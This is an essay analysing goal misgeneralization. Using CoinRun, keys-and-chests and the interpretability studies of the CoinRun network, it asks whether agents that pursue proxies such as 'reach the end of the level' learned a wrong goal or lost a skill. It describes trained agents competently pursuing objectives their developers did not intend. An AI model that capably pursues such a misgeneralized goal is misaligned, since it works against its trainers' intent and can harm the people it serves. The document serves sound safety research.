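# Wrong goal or failed skill? How to read CoinRun, keys-and-chests and similar goal misgeneralization cases

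## The two readings and the terms they need

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine learning system still acts competently after its surroundings change, but works towards something other than what its trainers rewarded. The usual example is from CoinRun, a simple video game. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to fetch a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program mostly ran past it to the end of the level, and they concluded that it had learned the wrong goal. Another reading is that a skill failed, perhaps because the program did not detect the coin in its new place or could not work out how to get there.

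The doubt arises from the researchers' own wording. In 2022 Langosco, Koch and colleagues revised the paper and renamed it *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The new introduction explains the term with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" once the coin is somewhere else, which sounds like a failure of perception. Yet the slides for their conference talk distinguish goal misgeneralization from a failure of capabilities, which they illustrate with an agent whose view of the game they had corrupted by changing the contrast of the picture. That agent presumably cannot recognize what is in front of it either, so it is unclear why one is a failure of goals and the other a failure of capabilities.

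The researchers sort failures by what the agent can still do, not by what went wrong inside it. Judging whether that is good enough requires defining some terms.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the program to collect more of them. In CoinRun, the agent controls a figure that starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and enemies, and the reward comes when the figure touches the coin. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the figure gets the coin, dies or runs out of time. The policy is the rule that chooses a move based on what is on the screen. Later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones. Koch and colleagues used a discount of 0.999 per time step, so a coin a hundred steps away counts for about 90 per cent as much as a coin now. The value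 function estimates, for any given screen, the discounted reward still to come if the agent keeps following its current policy.

Koch and colleagues trained all their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method. One image-processing network feeds two outputs, the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which is the value function. The agent plays for a while, and for each move PPO compares what followed with what the critic had predicted. Moves that turned out better than predicted become more probable on similar screens, and moves that turned out worse become less probable. PPO does this by adjusting the network to raise the average of min(ρA, ρ′A), where A is the amount by which the outcome exceeded the prediction, ρ is the ratio of the move's new probability to its old one, and ρ′ is ρ confined to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. This limit removes any gain from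 changing a move's probability by more than a fifth based on one batch of play. PPO also adjusts the critic's predictions towards the rewards the agent received. After training, the critic is not used, and the actor alone picks the moves. The network has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture.

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a benchmark of arcade-style games by Cobbe and colleagues in which a program generates the levels at random. Koch and colleagues normally trained on 100,000 such levels. An agent that always played the same level could memorize a sequence of moves, but with this much variety it has to learn skills that work in unfamiliar levels, such as jumping over whatever obstacle comes next. A new level from the same generator therefore poses little new difficulty. A distribution shift, by contrast, is a systematic difference between the conditions of training and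 use, as when a robot trained in a simulator has to work in a real building, or when the coin is no longer at the end of the level.

Two years before the coin experiment, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) used a thought experiment to describe what might go wrong under such a shift. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red, and it earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In those mazes, a reward of 1 for reaching anything red would be equivalent. If the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it might reliably go to the doors or reliably go to the red objects. A footnote adds that it might also fail to generalize at all.

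Redness here is a proxy, a feature that coincides with reward in training but not later. The training data are also underspecified, meaning they fit several solutions that differ elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this as two settings of a network's parameters that both perform well in training but behave differently in the test. Which setting training produces depends on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and on inductive biases, the tendencies of the architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others. Koch and colleagues list conditions that should favour a proxy: it is simpler than the true reward, it appears more often, or the agent can predict it easily while the true reward is hard to predict. They concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin when the coin and the end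 of the level always coincided in training. They think this is what makes the problem hard, because realistic environments contain many such coincidences.

The last leaning on their list concerns difficulty of prediction. An agent might settle on a proxy because the real object of reward is hard to pick out, in which case a perceptual limit would cause the wrong goal.

### What counts as a wrong goal

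The 2022 paper defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong ...". Researchers train the agent on a reward R, the intended objective. After a distribution shift, the agent still acts capably but earns little of R and appears to be maximizing a different reward R′, the behavioural objective. The first half of the quoted definition is the retained-capability criterion, under which a failure counts as one of goals only if the agent's skills survive the shift. If they do not, Koch and colleagues call it a capability generalization failure. Both differ from reward misspecification, in which the agent scores highly on a badly chosen reward rather than poorly on a good one.

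Koch and colleagues define "goal" using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. They do not assume that anything inside the network represents the goal. Without such a test of usefulness, everything would have goals. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one can always say a bottle cap's objective is to behave like a bottle cap. Shah and colleagues also start from the intentional stance, but unlike Koch and colleagues, they require that the agent still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. If it is not, they call the case a capability failure.

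Koch and colleagues argue that the distinction matters because an incompetent agent can do only limited damage, while an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective can use its skills to reach states that are arbitrarily bad by the true reward. The incompetent agent's damage is limited to accidents that follow from its incompetence, though these can be serious, as when a self-driving car fails to brake. The capable agent becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. This is an argument about future systems and not a finding from CoinRun, where the worst outcome is a missed coin. But it explains why the label matters for CoinRun too. If the agent simply cannot see the coin, it is a much weaker example of the danger that made people interested in it.

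### Where the distinction came from

The idea is older than the experiments. Koch and colleagues trace public discussion of related worries to 2016, and credit two 2019 texts with perhaps the first explicit statement of the distinction. One of these, a paper by Hubinger and colleagues, is mainly about a narrower case, a trained network that itself searches through options for those that score well on some internal objective. They write of such a system that "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

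The other text, *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), is a short forum post by one of the same authors. It proposes splitting robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working in new conditions, into two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". A system that breaks down lacks robustness on the first axis, and one that competently achieves something else lacks it on the second. More robustness is therefore not always better, since a thoroughly confused system may be preferable to one that stays competent with the wrong objective. Mikulik admits that there is no obvious way to measure the two axes, whereas single-axis robustness can be measured by the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

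Readers of *2-D Robustness* later questioned in the comments whether capability failures can always be told apart from failures of objective. One offered a misclassified picture of a panda as a pure capability failure, and another asked why it wasn't a failure of objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. A third replied that some cases are clearly capability failures, such as robots that plan by search and do badly in a new domain because the search is too hard for them. This commenter thought the distinction worth keeping because, as systems get larger, capability failures might fade while alignment failures get worse. The robot example is fair because the designers wrote the reward by hand and know what the planner is aiming at. Nobody wrote a goal into the coin agent, so its case looks more like the panda.

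Hubinger introduced the term "objective robustness" in 2020, and the first version of the coin paper, in 2021, followed this usage and reported "objective robustness failures". For the 2022 version, Koch and colleagues adopted "goal misgeneralization", a term Rohin Shah had proposed, to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon.

### The two readings

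On the wrong-goal reading, the agent perceives and plans well enough but pursues the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says outright that the coin agent learned to go to the end of the level rather than to collect the coin. This is still the standard description. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin agent as its example of how a model can acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions by learning the wrong lesson from training. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, describe the coin experiment and its companion experiments the same way, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the 2022 definition word for word.

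On the capability reading, some skill failed, and it matters which. Perception may have failed, so that the network does not detect a coin in an unfamiliar place. Representation may have failed. The coin and the wall at the end of the level always appeared together in training, so one internal feature could have come to stand for the pair, and the network would then respond to a coin on its own without identifying it as what earns reward. Or planning may have failed, so that the agent recognizes the coin but cannot work out what the new situation requires, such as going back for a coin it has already passed. Planning may also fail in a game of keys and chests, in which only opening chests earns reward and each chest uses up a key. An agent that keeps gathering keys after it has enough for every chest may value keys for their own sake, or may not have worked out that the extra ones are useless.

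These descriptions imply different things about what is inside the network. If perception failed, the network's internal activity should barely change when a coin appears in an odd place. If representation failed, the activity should change, but in a way that mixes up the coin with its usual surroundings. If only planning failed, the coin's position should be readable from the network, but the agent should be unable to manage the route. The wrong-goal reading in its plain form requires that the coin's position is readable and that the agent can manage the route but goes elsewhere anyway.

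Behaviour alone shows much less. The group's contrast example corrupts the whole picture, including platforms and enemies. Shah and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent in a three-dimensional world got stuck in one spot and did nothing coherent when they flipped its view upside down. Moving a coin leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so the agent runs and jumps as before and passes the test of retained capability. But an agent that had lost only its ability to spot coins would run and jump just as well. The corrupted picture and the moved coin could therefore differ only in extent, with perception failing everywhere in the first case and for a single object in the second.

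Some papers have raised such doubts, mostly in passing. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) says that goal misgeneralization is often hard to tell from capability misgeneralization, and that in real settings a wrong goal may lead to a capability failure. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the two-way division a sensible abstraction from a behavioural standpoint, but points out a difficulty with agents that propose targets to themselves and estimate which ones they can reach. Evaluating a target is a skill that can fail to generalize, so such an agent may head for a bad target because it misjudged how good the target was.

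The two readings are compatible. Training never rewarded the coin agent for detecting coins as such, because heading for the end of the level was enough to find every one. A missing coin detector is therefore roughly what one would expect in an agent that had learned the wrong goal, and a defender of the wrong-goal reading can accept the blindness as a side effect. A defender of the capability reading will reply that an agent that cannot detect the coin has not passed it over in favour of anything. The dispute is partly about the network and partly about the word "goal", specifically whether an agent can have the wrong goal when it could not pursue the right one. The extra condition in Shah and colleagues' definition rules this out, while Koch and colleagues' definition leaves it open.

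## What the CoinRun agent does when the coin is moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced CoinRun in 2018, before the dispute over goals, to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. Each attempt at a level lasts at most 1,000 time steps. The designers kept the game easy enough that an agent trained for long enough on enough levels plays almost perfectly, so the difficulty of the original game does not explain poor scores in a modified one.

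*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes the version of CoinRun that the goal experiments use. The agent receives a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions. It must avoid stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms. This version is considerably harder than the original because it no longer paints the character's velocity onto the picture, so a single frame doesn't show how fast the character is moving. To measure how well an agent could score without seeing the game, Cobbe and colleagues also trained a policy with the picture masked out. It scored about 5 out of 10 on CoinRun. The coin is worth 10, so this policy must have reached it in about half of the ordinary levels, evidently by moving right blindly.

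### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million time steps on levels where the coin always lay beside the right-hand wall. They then tested it, without further training, on levels where the coin was in a random place the agent could reach. Reaching the end of a test level earned no reward unless the coin happened to be there.

In the test, the agent reached the end of the level as competently as before but usually left the coin behind. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about the first version of the paper, reports that the agent goes to the end of the level unless it happens to run or jump into the coin on the way. Langosco and colleagues saw this behavior in several training runs with different random starting values. An agent that another group had trained and published behaved the same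 way when jbkjr and Langosco put it in the modified levels. Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers behind that agent, commented under the post that there was no doubt the CoinRun agent was "best described as trying to get to the end of the level". The phrase "best described" is fair, because the experiment up to this point shows only where the agent went.

### Randomizing some of the coins

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels sharply reduced the failure (to about a third, as estimated by adamShimi, a commenter on the forum post), and higher percentages reduced it further.

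The incentive to pursue the coin was surprisingly weak. An agent that ignored the coin in those few levels would give up at most 2 per cent of the available reward, and less in practice, because it would bump into some of the coins anyway. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. In their theorem, α is the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour, and ε is how far training may fall short of the best possible average reward. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α in training. If α is no larger than ε, such a policy therefore counts as good enough, although it may do badly once the proxy and the goal call for different behaviour in most levels. The theorem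 establishes only that training could end with this policy. Whether it does depends on the inductive biases, which the theorem leaves out.

In CoinRun, 2 per cent was the smallest share above zero that Langosco and colleagues tried, so we can't tell from their work whether a smaller share would have had the same effect. The figure also doesn't carry over to other games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three simple maze games and varied the share from one level in 100,000 to one in ten. Under ordinary training, the failure persisted in two of the games until the share reached about 10 per cent, while about 1 per cent was enough to prevent it in the third.

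Both readings are consistent with the CoinRun result. On the wrong-goal reading, the stray coins taught the agent to go for the coin instead of the end of the level. On the capability reading, they first rewarded the network for learning what a coin looks like away from the wall. The result does rule out a cruder explanation, that an agent with this architecture and training method cannot learn to find coins in odd places, because agents learned to do so with a little practice. But these were new agents, so their success does not show what the original agent could detect.

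The figure that reports the sweep also plots how often the agents died or got stuck, which Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability. They counted missed coins on the test levels, but deaths and stuck agents on the training levels, where the coin was mostly at the end. The figure therefore doesn't show how often the agents died on the test levels, although the retained-capability criterion depends on how the agent copes there. The evidence that the agent kept its skill in the test is that it visibly reaches the end so often.

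This also makes the sweep harder to interpret. A missed coin counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent then reaches the end, so an agent that died more often would register fewer such failures. adamShimi noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of random coins grew, and guessed that some agents had learned that running right was not enough but had not become skilled enough to do better. If deaths rose on the test levels too, part of the improvement would come from agents that died before reaching the end. Deaths would have to rise a great deal to explain a drop of two thirds, though, and a replication that measured reward, which deaths would lower, found a similar improvement.

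### A replication with a different agent

Shah and colleagues ran that replication with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and drew on almost 100 million levels. Their agent also had a memory, a network component that carries information from one picture to the next. They trained ten agents from different random starting values and tested them over 1,000 episodes. They placed the coin by picking a horizontal position, in steps of a tenth of the level's length, and letting the coin drop until it landed on something solid.

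The agent that had trained with the coin at the end again went to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle. Shah and colleagues point out on their video website that it still dodges monsters and obstacles, after which the episode runs out of time with no reward. They label these clips as cherry-picked and link to randomly selected ones for comparison. This agent has a memory, yet it fails in the same way as Langosco and colleagues' agent, which has no record of a coin once the coin has left the screen. The replication therefore makes it much less plausible that the earlier agent fails to go back for the coin because it lacks a memory.

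Shah and colleagues also varied the training levels, but they changed the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels. They trained an agent on levels where the coin could lie anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent, and it collected coins anywhere in a test level, including the first four fifths, where it had never seen one in training. This counts slightly against the perceptual reading, on which the agent fails to detect or represent the coin in its new place, because it suggests that an unfamiliar position is not much of an obstacle in itself. A defender of that reading can answer that coins in the last fifth often lay some way from the wall, so this agent had to learn to tell the coin from the wall, whereas the original agent never had to.

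### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes collect it, because the coin often lies in its path. To judge whether an agent is drawn to the coin, we need to know how often it would hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated this rate by measuring how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would hit it. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline implies, so the sight of the coin may have attracted the agent slightly.

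Shah and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and found that their original agent earned nearly identical reward whether or not the coin was visible. They concluded that it was hitting coins at random on its way to the end. The two results could both be correct, since the agents, the algorithms and the rules for placing the coin all differed. But a small gap that appears in only one of two experiments is weak evidence for coin-seeking. Even a real gap would show only that a visible coin slightly changes the agent's route, perhaps because the agent responds weakly to coins or because it jumps differently when there is an extra object on the screen.

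Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) provide a third measurement in *CoinRun*. They trained a standard agent as Langosco and colleagues had and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent, though known for ignoring the coin, got it in 59.13 per cent of them. They compared it with a crude policy that ignores the picture and switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down. This policy got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, so a policy can collect the coin in most levels without looking for it.

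The difference of 3.63 points is too large to be explained by the random choice of levels, which accounts for a few tenths of a point with 50,000 levels. The trained agent may seek coins slightly, or it may just survive better, which Armstrong and colleagues find plausible. It has learned to avoid monsters and lava and to keep from getting stuck, so it may more often live long enough to bump into a coin.

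If anything, the trained agent's lead is small given how much better it survives. In ordinary levels, Cobbe and colleagues' blind policy reached the coin about half the time, while a well-trained agent gets it nearly every time. When the coin can be anywhere, the trained agent's lead over a similarly crude policy shrinks to less than four points. Part of the reason must be that an agent has to survive only half the level to reach a coin halfway along. The crude policy may also hit coins by jumping at random, while a skilful runner jumps over them. The two policies differ in too many ways for the gap to show how much of it comes from an interest in coins. Making the coin invisible is a better control, because it removes only the sight of the coin and leaves the agent's skills and habits the same. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that their scores differ considerably from those of Langosco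 and colleagues. One of the earlier paper's authors told them that it had used a different baseline, but that their own scoring method was reasonable. The two papers' percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

### The ACE experiment

Armstrong and colleagues measured the standard agent mainly as a baseline for their own method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which is meant to infer which reward the designers intended when the training data fit more than one. ACE first learns to tell rewarded situations from unrewarded ones on the ordinary training levels. It then collects images from the first 50 time steps of 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right and receiving no information about reward. By comparing the new images with the old ones, it produces two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other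 to getting the coin.

From there, either a "prudent" agent maximizes the average of the two candidates, or a person looks at one typical picture for each candidate and picks the right one, which provides one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps, 0.05% of the original training, on levels with randomly placed coins. Its only reward was its own estimate of whether it had got the coin.

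| Policy | Share of levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Crude move-right baseline | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the best result a more than fourfold improvement. They divide the ACE agent's margin over the baseline, 16.20 points, by the standard agent's, 3.63. This ratio means little because the baseline is a poor estimate of how an agent indifferent to the coin would perform. The ACE agent's gain of about 12.6 points over the standard agent is more informative. The ACE agent still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the paper does not separate deaths from coins left behind.

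Outsiders also cannot check how ACE arrived at its two candidates, because the algorithm is proprietary and the report comes from a team led by the company that owns it. The comparison with the standard agent is uneven too. The standard agent had never seen a level with the coin out of place, whereas ACE had unlabelled pictures from such levels and then further practice on those levels. The result is therefore better evidence about how to repair the failure than about its nature, because quick retraining could work either by drawing on skills the agent already had or by teaching it those skills.

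### What the behaviour permits

Several descriptions fit the agent's behavior in training equally well. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests two goals, "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level" and "go to the end of the level", and mentions "always travel to the right" in a footnote. The behavior also fits an agent whose goal is "get the coin" but which fails to recognize or reach the coin in the test.

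The results with the coin moved are strong evidence against any goal that includes picking it up, provided the agent can recognize and reach the coin. Ordinary test levels are much less useful for distinguishing "reach the end" from "move right", because the wall stops the agent in either case. According to the same post, telling these goals apart would require levels where the agent doesn't start at the left edge or the end isn't at the right edge. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent kept going through it, which favours "move right".

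The crude baseline only moves right, but the trained agent also dodges and sometimes stays put. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues illustrate, the standard agent stays on the left, near a group of monsters, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin. Langosco and colleagues would class a stuck agent as a failure of capability. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the same behaviour to the agent's goal. An agent heading for the far end has to get past the monsters alive, but an agent that is after the coin only has to touch it before they arrive, because the level then ends. On this account, the agent appears to lack skill because the wrong goal made the level harder. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on a single level, and an agent that was merely bad at getting past monsters would have stayed in the same spot.

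Another picture shows the standard agent at the right-hand wall, jumping up and down against it indefinitely, with the coin in view below and behind it. Memory cannot be the problem, because the coin is on the screen. An agent that recognized the coin, was drawn to it and could make its way back would turn round, so this agent must lack at least one of those traits. The jumping itself is weaker evidence than it looks. In training, every successful episode ended at the coin, beside the wall, so the agent had no practice at reaching the wall and finding no coin. It may be repeating whatever the last few steps of a level normally require.

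An inability to make its way back is a poor explanation of the agent's failure as a whole, because the agent also runs past coins that lie ahead of it, and at least some of those must have needed only a small detour. It may explain the level with the wall, since training gave the agent little reason to practise going left for a coin.

The idea that the agent seeks coins but does not recognize this one is harder to dismiss. The coin was on the right in every training level, so an agent that sought coins and saw none would do well to run right, and on reaching the wall it would have nowhere better to go. The standard agent behaves this way. Shah and colleagues' invisible coin does not distinguish the two explanations, since an agent that cannot recognize the coin and one that is indifferent to it would earn the same reward with the coin hidden. The slight pull that Langosco and colleagues measured,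 if real, would count against both a complete failure to recognize the coin and complete indifference to it.

The main reason to doubt the perceptual reading without inspecting the network is that the coin looks the same in the middle of a level as at the end. Networks of this type apply the same filters across the whole picture, so a change of position alone should not hide the coin. But moving the coin also changes its surroundings, because the wall is no longer next to it. The network may have learned to recognize the coin and the wall only as a pair.

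## Whether the CoinRun network detects the coin

In 2020, a year before the coin experiment, Jacob Hilton and four colleagues studied which objects a CoinRun agent's network responds to. They had trained the agent with PPO for about two billion time steps, and it failed only about one ordinary level in 200. This is the published agent that jbkjr and Langosco later saw ignoring moved coins, so the study gives a fairly detailed account of what one such network contained.

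### A feature for coins

The network has five convolutional layers, followed by layers that combine information from the whole picture. A convolutional layer passes small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Hilton's group focused on the third layer, which has 32 channels, because its activity was the easiest to relate to objects in the game.

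They used attribution, a method that estimates how much each part of an input or hidden layer contributed to an output, in this case the critic's value estimate. Write a for the numbers in the third layer on a given picture, and F for the rest of the network, which turns those numbers into the estimate. The attribution to one number aᵢ is aᵢ multiplied by the average of ∂F/∂aᵢ, the sensitivity of the estimate to that number, as the whole layer rises from zero to a. They took this average over ten steps. Each attribution belongs to a particular channel at a particular place, and together they add up to approximately F(a) − F(0), the estimate minus its value when the whole layer is zero.

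That still leaves 32 grids for every picture. To find a few recurring patterns in them, the group used non-negative matrix factorization. They collected a few thousand pictures from the agent's play and made a table of attributions, with one row for each position in each picture and one column for each channel. The method approximates each row as a sum of a few patterns across the columns, with no negative weights. Attributions can be negative, so they first separated the positive and negative parts. Each resulting pattern, or feature, was close to a single channel. To work out what a feature detects, they looked at the patches of picture where it responded most strongly.

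One feature detected coins, and it usually raised the value estimate. The coin is the only source of reward, so the estimate amounts to the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted for delay. At one point the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as if it were a coin. The jump lasted a single time step, which was too brief to affect what the agent did.

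So this network did respond to coins, at least in ordinary levels. But the coin in those levels always lay by the wall, so a feature that responded only to coins beside a wall would have looked the same as one that responded to coins anywhere. The false alarm fits that possibility, although we can't tell from one incident whether the same shape would have had the same effect away from a wall.

A positive attribution to the coin in ordinary levels is also weak evidence of how much a coin would raise the critic's estimate elsewhere. Hilton's group gave an example to explain why some attributions had an unexpected sign. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. One network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The totals are the same as long as the coin and wall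 appear together, and nothing in training favours one network over the other. But a coin without the wall would raise the second network's estimate by three times as much as the first's.

The group also proposed that interpretable features arise only when training is varied enough, which they called the diversity hypothesis and considered highly unproven. When they trained on just 100 levels, the features became much harder to interpret. CoinRun's generator varies the layout but always puts the coin at the end of the level. If the hypothesis is right, we should not expect a clean feature for the coin itself, because training never required one.

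### An agent blind to saws

To check that their features did what they appeared to do, Hilton's group edited the network by hand. They removed the third-layer direction v that corresponded to buzzsaws by changing the next layer's weights so that they first multiply the incoming activity by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², which removes the component along v. Because v was close to a single channel, this is nearly the same as disconnecting that channel. They made a second network in the same way by removing the feature for enemies moving left, and ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the share of levels each one failed, by cause.

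| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The network without its buzzsaw feature is a clear case of a perceptual deficit, since its makers caused the fault and we know what it is. The network still runs, jumps, avoids enemies and finishes most levels, and nobody would say that it had acquired the goal of touching saws. An agent can therefore keep nearly all its skills while being partly blind to one kind of object.

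An agent that fails to detect the coin would keep running right, just as one that fails to detect a saw would run into it. Ending up at the far wall makes the coin case look like the pursuit of something else, while hitting a saw looks like an accident, but this difference is weak evidence that the agent has a different goal.

A more important difference is the source of the fault. The edit removed a connection from a network that needed to detect saws, since hitting one ends the attempt. Moving the coin doesn't change the network, so any failure to detect the coin must come from how its existing filters and connections respond to a coin in new surroundings.

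The edit also left the network with some ability to detect saws. When Hilton's group made the saws invisible, the unedited agent hit them in 32.20 per cent of levels, so removing the feature had only about two fifths of the effect of hiding the saws. The network must have had other ways of detecting them. If the same is true of coins, the loss of one coin feature would not show that the network could no longer detect them. The group did not report removing the coin feature. Doing so would show how far the agent relied on the coin even in ordinary levels.

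### The coin loses its attribution

jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to the published network in levels with randomly placed coins. The coin generally no longer had a positive attribution. They also repeated the search for features using pictures from these levels. In the ordinary game one feature had clearly corresponded to coins, but now several features had coins among their strongest examples, some together with buzzsaws and others with coloured ground. None seemed to detect coins independently of their context. jbkjr and Langosco called the results "somewhat inconclusive" and thought that the network was sensitive to the coin in some way they could not pin down.

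This is the best direct evidence for the perceptual reading, but it is weaker than it first appears because the test changed more than the coin's position. In a comment under the post, Hilton pointed out that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, which shows the character's velocity as two grey squares, while the modified levels came from the later version without them. The missing squares could matter for the coin feature in particular, because it also responded strongly to one of them when the character was moving right at full speed.

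Hilton next objected to how jbkjr and Langosco had searched for features. They had used the modified levels both to choose the features and to measure their attributions. A coin feature might still have had some effect on the value estimate in those levels, but too little for the factorization to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the features in ordinary levels and then measuring their attributions in the modified ones. He also warned that a feature's top examples can mislead. One feature in his group's analysis had buzzsaws in all its top examples, yet it often responded to platforms without buzzsaws. Similarly, a feature whose top examples are full of coins may give coins only a small weight.

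Even if the coin's attribution did fall, the cause could be in either half of the network. The lower layers may respond less to a coin in the open, making the coin feature less active. Or the feature may be as active as before, but the upper layers no longer raise their estimate in response. Hilton guessed that both were happening and said it would be interesting to check. The first case would be a failure to detect the coin. The second is harder to classify, because the network would detect the coin but not treat it as a sign of reward.

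A fault in the upper layers is plausible when the coin is behind the agent. The character is always in the centre of the picture, and in the original training the coin was always ahead of it, so no coin appeared in the left half. A convolutional filter that detects coins on the right will also detect them on the left. But the layers above, which combine information from different places, had no chance to learn what a coin on the left means. Something similar may be true of the agent that Armstrong and colleagues found jumping at the wall with the coin visible behind it.

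### What the critic predicts

jbkjr and Langosco also tracked the value estimate through one attempt at a modified level. It may have risen slightly at the coin, but it rose far more when the far wall came into view. A commenter asked whether they had tried this with more than one attempt, and the 2022 paper reports a larger test. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average estimates for 950 pictures from different stages of levels, with and without a coin visible. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

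They also mapped how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the coin stood out occasionally, and they acknowledged that it might matter somewhat. The averages don't rule this out. The false coin in Hilton's network had moved the estimate by only 3 points, and the many other differences between levels could easily hide an effect of that size.

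Langosco and colleagues describe this as the critic assigning high value to the proxy instead of the coin. The critic's output is a forecast of reward, not a preference as this wording suggests, and in these levels the forecast is wrong. It is highest when the agent has run past the coin and reached the wall, where the agent has almost no chance of getting the coin. An agent with the coin still ahead has a fair chance of bumping into it. This error is closer to a mistaken belief than to a mistaken desire, so the result fits a failure of prediction at least as well as a wrong goal.

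The critic helps to shape the actor during training, and a defender of the wrong-goal reading could point to this. But during training, a forecast based on the wall was accurate. Such a forecast is wrong only after the coin has moved, when the critic no longer influences the agent's moves.

### When actor and critic disagree

To test whether the actor was heading for the wall itself, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through it. In a typical attempt the critic's estimate peaked at about time step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An agent that followed the critic's estimates should have stayed there, or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, so the true rate of stopping is unlikely to be much above 3 per cent.

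Langosco and colleagues concluded that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to favour the wall. They attribute the difference to different inductive biases, which may come from the different jobs of the two outputs. The critic predicts discounted reward, which depends on how far away the end is, so the wall is a very useful cue. The actor only chooses the next move. In training, moving right was nearly always correct, whether or not the wall was in view, and the wall itself stopped the agent from going too far. Both outputs use the same convolutional layers, but each has its own layers on top, which training adjusts for different purposes, so the outputs can disagree in situations that never came up in training.

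The test is good evidence that the agent was not trying to reach the wall, but it does not show that the actor is indifferent to coins, since an agent still looking for one would also have reason to keep going. The agent may also have just been repeating what worked in training, as it may have been when it jumped at the solid wall.

The disagreement makes it misleading to speak of the agent's goal without saying which output is meant. A goal in the behavioural sense has to be the actor's, but nearly all the evidence about the network's internals so far concerns the critic. In his summary in the comments under the 2021 post, Rohin Shah states that both the policy and the value function pay much more attention to the wall than to the coin. However, the attributions reported in the post are for the value function, and its evidence about the policy is the agent's behaviour. If the critic ignores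 a moved coin because the shared layers fail to detect it, the actor cannot detect it either. But if the shared layers detect the coin and the critic's own layers discard that information, we can't infer anything about the actor from the critic's indifference.

### Evidence from the policy's upper layer

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) comes closest to examining the actor. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun and an expert agent on levels with randomly placed coins, then tested ways to decide when the expert should take over. One method handed over control whenever the first agent's choice of move was uncertain, for instance because no single move had a high probability. This happened most often at the far right wall and rarely when the agent met a coin in the middle of a level, so a misplaced coin seems to have had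 little effect on the actor's uncertainty. The uncertainty at the wall could mean that the network detected that the coin was missing, but reaching the wall without the level ending is an unfamiliar situation for the agent anyway.

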